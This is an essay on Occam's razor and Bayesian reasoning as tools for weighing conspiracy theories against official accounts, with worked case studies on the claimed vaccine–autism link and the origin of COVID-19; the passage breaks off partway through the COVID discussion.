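# Occam's razor as a guide to choosing between conspiracy explanations and official accounts, and its limits

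## What Occam's razor says, and how it applies to claims of conspiracy

Occam's razor, or the principle of parsimony, is the rule that, other things being equal, one should prefer the explanation that assumes less. It is named after William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", but the idea is older. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, traces it to Aristotle's saying that nature does nothing in vain, which Isaac Newton later used in his own rules of reasoning.

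People also use the rule outside science, often in disputes between an official account and a conspiracy theory. An official account is the explanation given by the body with public responsibility for a matter, whether or not it is true. A conspiracy theory, in the neutral sense that most philosophers prefer, is an explanation that gives a main causal role to a group acting together in secret. For example, a health agency explains an outbreak, critics reply that the agency is hiding the real cause, and someone on one side argues that the simplest explanation is the likeliest. To judge that argument, one has to know what counts as assuming less, and why assuming less should bear on whether an explanation is true.

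### Three readings of "simpler"

The clause "other things being equal" limits the razor to cases where two explanations fit the evidence equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes the biologist Kent Holsinger's remark that such ties are comparatively rare. If only one of the explanations accounts for a document, other things are not equal, and an appeal to the razor is premature.

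An explanation can be simpler in at least three common senses. It can involve fewer kinds of things, make fewer separate assumptions, or rely on simpler laws and principles. An explanation that is simpler in one sense can be more complicated in another. When astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it, they added an object to the solar system, which let them keep the laws of celestial mechanics simple.

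Counting kinds of things rarely separates an official account from a conspiracy theory, since both sides agree that there are officials, files, telephones and motives. The other two readings of the razor do separate them, but sometimes favor opposite sides. Jared Millson's introductory essay *Conspiracy Theories* gives the example of an international trade agreement. Explaining it by the leaders' secret desire for a world government requires one cause, while the ordinary explanation requires many competing national interests, so the conspiracy theory looks simpler. Very often, though, the conspiracy is added to the ordinary causes. Believers in "Pizzagate" held that children were at a pizza shop because of a child-trafficking ring, but they still had to accept that children also go to pizza shops for pizza, so the ring was an additional cause.

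The encyclopedia also distinguishes believing the simpler theory from adopting it as a working theory. An investigator can sensibly start with the simpler account without yet believing it, because it is easier to test or takes fewer resources to pursue.

### When simplicity is evidence of truth

Simple theories are easy to remember and pleasant to look at, but neither quality is a reason to think them true. Sober has spent much of his career studying what would be. In a public lecture on PBS Wisconsin, he described Newton's answer, which was that God made the laws of nature simple and gave human beings a matching taste for simple theories. Anyone who doesn't accept that answer needs another reason to connect simplicity with truth.

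Sober thinks parsimony is evidence in some settings, for reasons particular to those settings, and no evidence at all in others. His essay *Parsimony* gives the example of the genetic code. Nearly all living things share one code, and Francis Crick argued from this that they all descend from a single ancestor. One origin is a more parsimonious hypothesis than twenty-seven separate origins, but the argument works only because of two biological assumptions. The first is that the code is arbitrary, so separate origins would probably have produced different codes. The second is that natural selection weeds out organisms whose code changes. Given these assumptions, a shared code is what one would expect if there was a single ancestor and very surprising if there were several. Without them, the greater parsimony of a single origin would not be evidence for it.

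The same form of argument can favour a conspiracy. If three officials, questioned separately, give the same false date in the same words, a shared script is a simpler explanation than three independent mistakes, and it makes the matching answers far more probable. This too rests on the local assumption that the three had not all read the same mistaken press release.

Some critics reject the razor altogether. A column in Scientific American, *Contrary to Occam's Razor, the Simplest Explanation Is Often Not the Best One*, argues that without prior assumptions about God and nature, nobody has a good reason to prefer simple explanations. In *The Perils of Parsimony*, the philosopher William Roche (2018) also rejects the general rule that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious of two theories is the more probable. These objections count against the razor as a universal law, but not against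 Sober's local version. Under that version, anyone who invokes the razor in a dispute about officials must say which facts about officials make the simpler story more likely in that case.

Daniel Steel's review of Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors* describes the two justifications for the razor that Sober accepts. The first is that a simpler hypothesis sometimes makes the evidence more probable, as with the genetic code. The second is that a simpler model may predict better, because a model with many adjustable parts can fit old data perfectly and then predict new data badly. This second justification matters much more for fitting curves than for judging whether a particular ministry lied in a particular year.

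### What an extra assumption costs

One link between simplicity and probability needs no local facts. The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability of either claim alone. For claims H and J,

P(H and J) = P(H | J) × P(J),

where P(H | J) means the probability of H on the supposition that J is true. No probability is greater than 1, so multiplying P(J) by P(H | J) leaves it as it was or makes it smaller. People find this surprisingly hard to respect. *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter of Sober's 2015 book, recounts the experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student with a concern for social justice, and asked whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Well over half of the subjects chose the second description, though every feminist bank teller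 is a bank teller. A detail that makes a story hang together better also makes it less probable.

Each uncertain assumption lowers a theory's probability. If a theory needs five independent things to be true, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole theory has a probability of 0.59. With ten such assumptions, it falls to 0.35. But assumptions about people are seldom independent. If officials have decided to hide a mistake, they may well have shredded a file about it too, so adding the shredding lowers the theory's probability only a little. An elaborate plot whose ten steps all follow from one decision can therefore be more probable than a short account that needs three unconnected coincidences. The number of assumptions is only a rough guide to how much they lower a theory's probability.

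The rule also supports less than people who cite it against conspiracy theories tend to think. Suppose a hospital has given patients the wrong dose of a drug. The statement that the hospital made a mistake is at least as probable as the statement that it made a mistake and managers hid it, or the statement that it made a mistake and managers did not hide it. But the rule does not rank the two longer statements, because each adds one claim to the first. Sober calls the advice to leave out an unneeded claim the razor of silence, and the advice to deny it the razor of denial. Only the razor of silence follows from these probabilities. A defender of the hospital can fairly say that nobody has yet shown a cover-up, but needs evidence about how hospitals behave to say that there was none.

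### How evidence can outweigh simplicity

A simple theory that starts out more probable than its rival can still end up less probable once the evidence is considered. Bayes' theorem shows how, by relating two quantities that are easy to confuse. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before one considers the evidence in question. Its likelihood, in the technical sense, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Sober illustrates the difference with a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, a noise would be very probable, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood, but it remains absurd because its prior probability is minute.

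For two rival hypotheses the theorem takes a convenient form in odds:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)].

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In Sober's medical example, one person in a thousand has tuberculosis, and a test comes out positive for 96 percent of people with the disease and 2 percent of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 48. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1 percent, but it is still under 5 percent. A second positive result, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 48 again and raises the probability to about 70 percent.

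Suppose, for example, that an agency has given the public false information. Either it made an honest error, believing what it said, or it erred and then concealed the error. Suppose also that experience with such agencies puts the prior odds at 100 to 1 in favour of honest error. An inquiry then finds that the agency's files on the matter no longer exist. If routine clear-outs destroy such files one time in a hundred, and people who are hiding something destroy them half the time, the missing files are 50 times as probable under concealment. The odds in favour of honest error fall to 2 to 1. Then a manager's note turns up asking staff to stop putting their doubts in writing. This is 10 times as probable under concealment, so the odds become 1 to 5. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability of concealment has risen from 1 percent to 33 percent to 83 percent, although the relative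 simplicity of the two explanations has not changed.

That calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. A second report that the same files are missing would have a ratio close to 1 and would barely change the odds. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. Had they been 10,000 to 1, the same two discoveries would have left honest error ahead by 20 to 1. Two people can therefore agree about every document and still reach different conclusions because they began with different views of how often agencies hide things. Much apparent disagreement about simplicity is probably disagreement about those starting views.

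Failure to find evidence of a concealment is itself evidence against it. Suppose that a thorough inquiry would expose a concealment four times out of five, and that it finds nothing. That result is certain if there was nothing to find and has a probability of one in five if there was, so the odds shift by a factor of 5 towards honest error. If the odds of honest error against concealment were 1 to 5 before the inquiry, they are now even. A believer in the concealment may answer that the investigators were part of it. This is a protective assumption, one that somebody adds to a theory only to save it from contrary evidence. It makes the theory fit the evidence again, but it also adds another claim that must be true for the theory to hold.

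Such replies are not always unreasonable. Brian Keeley points out in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) that conspirators, unlike the objects of natural science, plant false leads. Richard Nixon did so over Watergate, the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and its cover-up, and investigators who had dropped their suspicions at the first failed test would never have exposed him. Keeley focuses on how the distrust grows. Each protective assumption adds people and institutions that the believer can no longer trust, until the believer has few ways left to know anything.

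### Why the wording matters

The argument so far assumes that people can count a theory's assumptions. This is harder than it looks, because the count depends on the language used to state the theory. Anyone can invent a word that stands for all of a theory's assumptions and then state the theory in one short sentence.

Luigi Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, uses the example of a German joke theory that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. According to the theory, people who have never been there confirm it, and people who claim to have been there are conspirators or their dupes, so they confirm it too. Since the theory is consistent with every possible observation, no observation can refute it. Scorzato adds that one cannot call it improbable either, because it involves alien forces and hidden organisations for which no statistics exist.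 He concludes that the only objection left is that it needs extra and complicated assumptions.

In ordinary words, the belief that Bielefeld does not exist needs two claims about lying where common sense needs one. Common sense holds that people in general lie less than 1 percent of the time. The believer adds an exception for people who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. But suppose we define "Ξ-people" (Ξ is the Greek letter xi) as everybody except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. The believer can then say that Ξ-people lie less than 1 percent of the time, which is as short as the common-sense claim because the exception is now part of the definition of "Ξ-people".

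Scorzato replies that, to benefit from the new word, the believer must use "Ξ-people" instead of "people" throughout history and science, and must know whether each witness, patient and survey respondent belongs to the class. No one has collected that information. Diet surveys, for example, do not record whether respondents ever lived in Bielefeld. The short version therefore cannot reproduce the measurements that the ordinary version can, so it is a different and less accurate theory. He proposes defining a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest statement that keeps its logical content and allows the same measurements with the same precision.

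This answers the trick well and gives "assumes less" a precise meaning, though Scorzato grants that in practice one can only estimate the quantity. His claim that probability can't be applied to the joke seems too strong. There may be no statistics on aliens, but the joke also involves large numbers of ordinary people telling the same lie, and we have plenty of experience of how hard that is to arrange.

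In real disputes, short, ordinary phrases often stand for many assumptions. "They covered it up" implies that particular people knew and agreed to keep quiet, and that nobody who found out has spoken. "It was a mix-up" is just as short, and it may imply that several separate safeguards failed on the same day. A fair comparison spells out both explanations in the same vocabulary before counting their assumptions.

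### From two explanations to four

People tend to hear "official account" and "conspiracy theory" as opposites, which causes problems. Keeley defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event in which a small group of people acting in secret is a significant cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives M. R. X. Dentith's list of the ingredients of a conspiracy, which are a group of conspirators, secrecy and a shared goal, so even a surprise party counts as one. Neither definition implies that a conspiracy theory is false or foolish. David Coady instead proposes that a conspiracy theory is an explanation that conflicts with the official one at the time.

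Coady's definition is closer to how people talk, but Millson brings out its awkward consequence. The reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein put forward a conspiracy theory when they linked the Watergate burglary to the Nixon administration. Officials later accepted the story. On Coady's definition it then stopped being a conspiracy theory, though not one of its claims had changed. The neutral definition avoids this, and on it some official accounts are themselves conspiracy theories. The official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is that members of al-Qaeda planned them in secret. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* asks what reason there could be for giving the name to those who call the attacks an inside job and withholding it from the official commission that investigated them. Keeley speaks of "dueling conspiracy theories" in the case of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, where the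 rival to the official story of a bomb plot included a plot by a federal agency to hide its own incompetence. (Philosophers also dispute whether conspiracy theories as a class deserve less initial belief, which is a question about prior probabilities and not about the meaning of the term.)

A bungle followed by a cover-up would neither vindicate the officials nor amount to a grand plot, so two explanations are too few. When an official account is disputed, there are at least four hypotheses about the institution behind it, and each would lead us to expect different internal records.

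| Hypothesis | What the institution did | What its records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate account | Gave a true explanation | Agreement with its public statements and with outside evidence |
| Honest error | Said or did something wrong while believing it right | Agreement with its public statements, but not with outside evidence |
| Concealment after the fact | Erred first, then hid or denied the error | Agreement with its public statements until someone notices the error, and a growing gap afterwards |
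| Planned deception | Set out from the start to mislead | A gap between private knowledge and public statements from the beginning |

The boundaries between these hypotheses are not perfectly sharp, since an official who suspects a mistake and avoids looking into it falls somewhere between honest error and concealment. Still, the fourfold division helps prevent two bad inferences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the official account has a 90 percent chance of being true, and that honest error has a probability of 9 percent, concealment 0.9 percent and planned deception 0.1 percent. New evidence then proves the account false but has no bearing on anyone's motives. Honest error now has a probability of 90 percent, concealment 9 percent and planned deception 1 percent. Critics who take the refutation as proof of a plot have skipped the most probable explanation. Defenders make the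 opposite mistake when they argue that the account must be true because a plot is very improbable. Before the new evidence, planned deception had a probability of only one in a thousand, but the account had one chance in ten of being wrong.

Ranking the four hypotheses by simplicity is not useful. An accurate account and a planned deception can both be simple explanations with a single cause. Concealment after the fact requires the most assumptions of the four, because it needs both an error and a decision to hide it. But an embarrassing error gives an institution a motive to hide it, so the second step may be much more likely than a count of assumptions would suggest.

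Hanlon's razor, "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity," applies to the choice between error and deception. It comes from Arthur Bloch's joke book *Murphy's Law Book Two* (1980), to which Robert J. Hanlon is said to have submitted it, and its name is a play on Occam's. A character in Robert Heinlein's 1941 novella "Logic of Empire" says much the same. Hanlon's razor does not follow from Occam's, since stupidity and malice are each a single cause. It is better understood as a claim about prior probabilities, that blunders are much more common than plots, and evidence is needed to judge whether that holds for institutions. Its weak point is the word "adequately", because stupidity may explain only part of what happened. It may explain why a hospital gave the wrong dose, but not why the dosing records disappeared a week after the first complaint.

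## Vaccines and autism: the claim that health agencies hide a link

Many people believe that childhood vaccines cause autism and that health agencies are hiding the link. The second claim depends on the first, since agencies can hide a link only if one exists. For about 25 years, the official account in the United States and elsewhere was that no link existed. Most of the early argument concerned MMR, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella that children usually receive soon after their first birthday.

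### From Wakefield's twelve children to a charge of concealment

Suspicion of MMR took hold with a paper in The Lancet in February 1998. Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and his co-authors described 12 children with bowel trouble and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. The parents of eight linked the first symptoms to the vaccine. The paper stated that the study had not proved a connection, but Wakefield told a press conference that children should have the three vaccines separately, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

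The paper was weak evidence even at face value. Nearly every British child received MMR early in the second year of life, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in that same year. Some would remember the signs appearing soon after the injection whether or not the vaccine caused them, and several of the families in the paper had reached the hospital through campaigners against MMR. The parents' reports were therefore almost as probable without a link as with one, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

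In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that a lawyer preparing a suit against the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and ten of the co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation. In January 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The Lancet retracted the paper the next month, and in May the council struck him off the medical register. In 2011 Deer compared the published cases with the children's medical records for the BMJ, a British medical journal. He found discrepancies in all 12 cases, and five of the children had shown developmental problems before they were vaccinated. The journal's editors called the paper a fraud.

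This removes the main evidence that drew attention to MMR, so the hypothesis that the vaccine causes autism goes back to roughly the probability it had before 1998. It doesn't prove MMR harmless, because a dishonest researcher can be right by accident.

The claim of a cover-up got its best support in 2014. In a 2004 study, Frank DeStefano and four colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, compared 624 autistic children in Atlanta with 1,824 other children from the same schools. Similar shares of the two groups had received the MMR vaccine by 18 months and by 24 months. By 36 months somewhat more of the autistic children had received it, which the team attributed to special preschool programmes that required vaccination for enrolment. In August 2014 one of the five, William Thompson, said through a lawyer that he and his co-authors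 had left out a statistically significant result suggesting that African American boys who received MMR before 36 months had a higher risk of autism. He added that he would never suggest that any parent avoid vaccinating a child. Congressman Bill Posey later read out a statement in which Thompson said that his co-authors had thrown study documents into a large bin and that he had kept copies.

Brian Hooker, a biochemical engineer with an autistic son, had been talking to Thompson by telephone. That same month he published a reanalysis of CDC data, which the agency made available to outsiders. By his calculation, African American boys who had the vaccine before 36 months were 3.4 times as likely to have an autism diagnosis as those who had it later. The journal retracted the article within two months. Its editors said that Hooker had not declared competing interests, which compromised the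 peer review, and that reviewers who examined the article after publication doubted its methods and statistics.

DeStefano's team had matched each autistic child with others of the same age, sex and school, and had allowed for the matching in the analysis. Hooker instead used a simple test of proportions on a subgroup in which few boys had gone without the vaccine until the age of three. He also compared several cut-off ages, both sexes and different racial groups, which made it more likely that one comparison would be significant by chance. It is also odd that his ratio for the 24-month cut-off was only about half his ratio for 36 months. Autism usually appears before the third birthday, so a vaccine that caused it should have its clearest effect on children vaccinated early.

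Thompson's complaint could still be partly right. Researchers who drop an awkward result have done something wrong, and if they also threw away papers to hide it, they covered it up. But such misconduct by a few CDC researchers would be very weak evidence that MMR causes autism. Anyone with vaccination records and diagnoses for enough children can look for a causal link, and the CDC doesn't control most of those records.

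### Records the CDC does not control

The best studies of vaccines and autism come from Denmark, where each resident has an identity number that lets researchers link the vaccination register to the psychiatric one. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), by Anders Hviid and colleagues, used these registers to follow 657,461 children, about 95 percent of whom had the MMR vaccine, according to the clinical digest 2 Minute Medicine. Over some five million person-years, doctors diagnosed 6,517 of the children with autism. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other vaccines, autistic siblings and further risk factors, the autism rate among children who had MMR was 0.93 times the rate among those who had not, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

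The top of that interval leaves room for a small hidden link. It allows an increase of about 2 percent, which would mean that MMR had caused roughly 120 cases among some 625,000 vaccinated children, or one in about 5,000. The study could have missed an effect smaller than that. Because the vaccine was not assigned at random, it could also have missed a larger effect if families who refuse the vaccine differ from other families in some way that nobody measured.

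A common reply is that the average hides a vulnerable minority. Hviid's team looked for one among children with autistic siblings and children with other risk factors, and found no consistent increase. *Autism occurrence by MMR vaccine status among US children with older siblings* (2015) examines the same question using an American health plan's insurance claims for 95,727 children. Of the 1,929 whose older sibling was autistic, 6.9 percent had an autism diagnosis, against 0.9 percent of the rest, so if the vaccine triggers autism in children with an inherited susceptibility, the effect should be easiest to find in this group. At age two, the children in this group who had received one dose had 0.76 times the risk of those who had received none, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval is wide, from 0.49 to 1.18. The low ratio probably doesn't mean that MMR protects against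 autism, since parents who already have one autistic child may put off the vaccine when the next one shows early signs.

In 1999, Brent Taylor and colleagues studied 498 autistic children in the United Kingdom. According to a CDC summary reprinted by the Association for Science in Autism Treatment, the age at diagnosis was the same for children who had MMR before 18 months, after 18 months or never, and regressions did not cluster after the injection. Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, and Hideo Honda and colleagues later found that autism diagnoses in Yokohama kept rising among children born too late to receive it. The newest and largest study, by Burstain, Burstain and Jacques, used electronic health records to follow more than 2.5 million American children, up to age eight where the records ran that long. A first dose between 11.5 and 24 months was not associated with more autism, as Technology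 Networks reported in *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds* (2026).

As the evidence on MMR came in, suspicion moved to ingredients of other vaccines, including thimerosal, a mercury preservative, and aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. MMR contains no aluminium, so studies of MMR do not test the suspicion about aluminium. Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues tested it in 2025 in a study of more than a million Danish children born between 1997 and 2018. *Large Danish Study* (2025), a summary by Statens Serum Institut, the state institute where they work, lists 50 conditions, including autism, for which they found no association with the amount of aluminium received. Each extra milligram was associated with a 7% lower rate of neurodevelopmental disorders taken together. However, nearly all Danish children receive some aluminium, so the study mostly compares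 children who received more with children who received less.

### How the claim has to grow

In 2004 a person could believe in a hidden link by assuming that five authors, and perhaps their managers, had misbehaved. Since then, believers have had to add an assumption to explain away each independent set of records.

| Evidence against a link | Who held the records | What a believer in a hidden link must add |
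|---|---|---|
| Atlanta comparison, 2004 | The CDC | The authors dropped the result that mattered |
| British cases, 1999 | British health services | British researchers missed the effect or hid it |
| Yokohama after 1993 | Japanese clinics | Some other cause took over when MMR stopped |
| Siblings study, 2015 | A private health plan | The analysts or their funders suppressed a risk |
| Two cohorts, 2019 and 2025 | Danish state registers | The Danish institute botched or falsified both |
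| Health records, 2026 | American hospitals and clinics | A further team missed the effect or hid it |

The two Danish cohorts share a row in the table because they share an institute, a set of registers and an author, so a single corrupt office could account for both. Treating every paper as independent evidence would overstate the case against a cover-up. Even so, the American Academy of Pediatrics, in a statement carried by Patient Care Online (2025), says independent researchers in seven countries have studied the question since 1998. By one calculation, a conspiracy that also included the drug companies would be exposed within a few years.

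In his paper on conspiracy theories, Keeley explains why this growth does more damage than ordinary failed predictions. He calls facts that an official account leaves out or contradicts "errant data", and Thompson's missing figure is an example. Keeley thinks such facts are worth investigating, but there will always be errors among the reported facts, so even the best theory will not fit all of them. He accepts that real conspirators plant false leads, as Nixon did, so his objection concerns trust. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. We believe these things because we trust journals, reviewers, universities, reporters and public inquiries to have checked. A believer in a plot who explains away one investigation has to distrust the investigators, then whoever should have caught the investigators, then the press for missing the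 story. The theory becomes less credible as more people must be in on it, and the believer loses trust in the sources on which all their other knowledge depends. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial. If a conspiracy could fake the Holocaust, it could fake anything, so the denier has no good reason left to believe that the Second World War took place.

He sets no point at which the distrust becomes too much, and I don't think anyone could set one in advance.

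A believer can also suppose that nobody conspired, but that researchers everywhere know finding a link would end their careers. That is one assumption instead of six, and it covers every country. But its predictions have fared badly. Researchers, including Hooker, have published papers reporting a link. And since February 2025, incentives in Washington have favored finding one, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had linked vaccines to autism for years, became US health secretary and took charge of the CDC.

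Kennedy's search for the causes of autism is about as close as this case comes to a test of the concealment claim, since people who expect to find a link now control the department accused of hiding one. After more than a year and a missed deadline, they had produced no evidence of a link, as Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026). That counts against concealment, but it is hard to judge how strongly, because the project is closed to outsiders and nobody can tell how thorough the search has been.

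### Desperate and glorious rescues

In 2023, the philosophers Nina Poth and Krzysztof Dolega used a distinction from Michael Strevens to analyze protective assumptions in Bayesian terms. Evidence tests a theory only together with helping assumptions, such as that the researchers were competent and honest, so when a prediction fails, one can always blame an assumption instead of the theory. Such a rescue is "glorious" if the theory turns out to be right, as Newton's mechanics did after astronomers attributed Uranus's irregular orbit to an unseen planet. It is "desperate" if the theory was improbable to begin with and nothing supports the new assumption except the need to save the theory.

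An invented example shows how a report of no link can lower both a person's belief in the link and her trust in the researchers. Suppose a mother is 90 percent sure that vaccines cause autism, and 95 percent sure that any given research team would find and report such a link. A team reports none. That result is certain if there is no link and has a 5 percent chance if there is one, so her odds in favour of a link fall by a factor of 20, from 9 to 1 to 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 31 percent. Her trust in the team also falls, from 95 to 66 percent. If a second, independent team also reports no link, her probability of a link falls to 2 percent and her trust in the first team returns to 93 percent, because the two results support each other.

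A father who starts out 99.9 percent sure is still 98 percent sure after the first report, and given his starting point, he can rationally conclude that the team almost certainly got it wrong. But three independent reports bring him down to 11 percent. To stay confident in the theory, he has to deny that the teams are independent and decide that because the Danes proved untrustworthy, the Japanese probably are as well. Unless he has separate evidence against the Japanese, this is a desperate way to save the theory, and his distrust is spreading as Keeley describes.

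Poth and Dolega concede that the distinction between glorious and desperate rescues is one of degree, and that many glorious rescues once looked desperate. For example, their analysis doesn't settle whether the belief that the CIA had a hand in the American crack epidemic is a glorious rescue or a desperate one. The vaccine case is easier to judge because so many independent groups have looked for a link to autism.

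### A claim that needs no plot

The best reply is to make narrower claims. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, a body of independent experts that advised the US government, reviewed the childhood vaccination schedule as a whole. It found no significant evidence that the schedule was unsafe, but also "few comparative studies evaluating the safety of different vaccine schedules". A 2012 report from the same institute had judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 did not change that conclusion, and the 2021 review found no new studies. For MMR, however, the reviewers had strong evidence of no association with autism.

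The unqualified statement that vaccines do not cause autism went further than the research on some individual vaccines. A critic can point this out without alleging wrongdoing, because agencies tend to fund research where they expect to find something. There is enough evidence to deny a link for MMR. For some other vaccines, the studies alone justify saying only that nobody has shown a link, and the case for denying one rests on a low prior probability. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a Boston University psychologist who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, points out that scientists know a great deal about what causes autism, and that it is primarily genetic.

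Later studies have closed some of the gap. In 2013 DeStefano and colleagues compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no relation between autism and the total number of antigens a child had received from vaccines by the age of two. Antigens are the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response. The count includes the infant vaccines as well as MMR, but the study came from the CDC, so critics who distrust the CDC will discount it. The Danish aluminium study did not come from the CDC, and it directly concerns the infant vaccines that contain aluminium. Good comparisons between children on the full American schedule and children with no vaccines remain scarce, because few children have had none, their families differ from others in many ways, and a randomised trial would leave half its subjects open to measles and whooping cough.

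The modest claim is a reason to do more studies, and a person can hold it and still think a link very unlikely. People often move from it to the claim that somebody is hiding the answer, which requires all the assumptions in the table above.

### The CDC rewrites its page

On 19 November 2025 the CDC adopted most of the critics' position. Its web page on autism and vaccines had stated that studies showed no link. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency said that the sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because no research had ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and had spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. The sentence remained on the page as a heading with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it was kept because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the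 senator and physician who chairs the Senate's health committee.

Kennedy told The New York Times that he had ordered the change personally. According to KFF Health News, nobody asked the CDC's own developmental disability group for its view. A spokesman for the health department defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science". The American Academy of Pediatrics called it false information, and autism researchers said they could no longer rely on the CDC.

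In July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to back a nominee for CDC director, the agency replaced the footnote about him with a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The rest of the page, including the passage about what studies have not ruled out, stayed the same, Disability Scoop reported in *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy backed the nominee but still called the page wrong. The next month, President Trump ordered a reduction in the vaccines recommended for children.

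The CDC's new page is right about the 2012 verdict on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines. But its central complaint rests on a standard that no study could meet, because no study can rule out every possibility of harm, however small. Its use of Danish research is also hard to defend. The CDC warns that Danish findings of no link may not apply to American children, who follow a different schedule, but then cites the Danish aluminium study for a 67 percent increase in Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. That study covered 50 conditions and several subgroups, so a few such increases would be expected by chance. The page also cites a 2010 paper that reported three times the risk of autism after a newborn hepatitis B vaccine. The publisher retracted that paper in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws in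 its methods, and in July NOTUS found the citation still in place (*The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study*).

Almost everything the CDC cited in November 2025 was years old. The main new item was the Danish aluminium study, whose overall result pointed away from a link. The person in charge, however, had changed. If Occam's razor meant "believe the agency", a careful parent would have had to change their mind between 18 and 20 November without any new evidence. The parent would also have had to choose between agencies, because the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that there is no link.

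An agency's statement is evidence only to the extent that the agency would have said something different if the facts were different. By that standard, the CDC's old statement on MMR was fairly good evidence, because it followed reviews that could have reached the opposite conclusion and agreed with the findings of researchers in countries where the CDC had no say. Kennedy had held his view for years before he ordered the new wording, and he would presumably have ordered it whether or not a link exists, so the new wording is almost no evidence either way.

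## The origin of COVID-19: both sides claim the simpler account

The origin of COVID-19 is harder to investigate than a link between vaccines and autism, because one government holds most of the records that might settle it. Researchers in several countries could study vaccines and autism without any help from the CDC. COVID-19 first appeared late in 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. Many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals as well as seafood. Wuhan is also home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading laboratory for the study of bat coronaviruses. The ancestor of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, almost certainly came from this group of viruses.

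One explanation for the origin of COVID-19 is spillover, in which the virus passed to people from an infected animal, as the virus that caused the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak did. The other is a laboratory accident. Supporters of each have argued that Occam's razor favors their explanation.

### One razor, two answers

Appeals to Occam's razor began early in the pandemic. On 20 March 2020 an official at the US National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, warned colleagues not to conclude too quickly that scientists had altered the virus. "Occam's razor is the best guidance here," the official wrote, meaning that natural processes could account for the virus. The email appears in *COVID-19 Release Part 2* (2026), a batch of papers from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. The official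 also would not clear the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and wanted analysts to "pin it down hard" before they accused it.

In a journal editorial, *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, the microbiologists Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021) concluded that Occam's razor favoured spillover from animals over a laboratory accident. For a laboratory accident, researchers must have collected the virus or its direct ancestor from a wild animal, brought it back, worked with it, and then let it get past their safety precautions and infect somebody. The three called this a confluence of low-probability events. They granted that spillover also requires a series of unlikely events. An animal has to carry a virus that can infect people, somebody has to meet that animal while it is infectious, and the virus has to multiply in that person and pass to others. In preferring spillover, they seem to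 have relied heavily on precedent, citing the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009, SARS, MERS (a coronavirus disease that people catch from camels) and HIV as diseases that came from animals. That is a good argument, but it is about frequency rather than simplicity, and it would be just as good if spillover had twice as many steps.

The scientist David Robert Grimes wrote a version of this argument for general readers in The Irish Times in March 2025. He argued that if a car with a history of battery trouble fails to start, a flat battery is a better explanation than a neighbour who sabotaged the engine overnight. Likewise, plagues have struck throughout history without a laboratory, so the laboratory is an unneeded assumption. The comparison leaves out what makes the case hard, that the first known outbreak was in Wuhan, which has a laboratory that experiments on coronaviruses. Nor were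 all past outbreaks natural. Casadevall and colleagues mention that vaccine experiments may have brought back an influenza virus in 1977, and two years later anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk.

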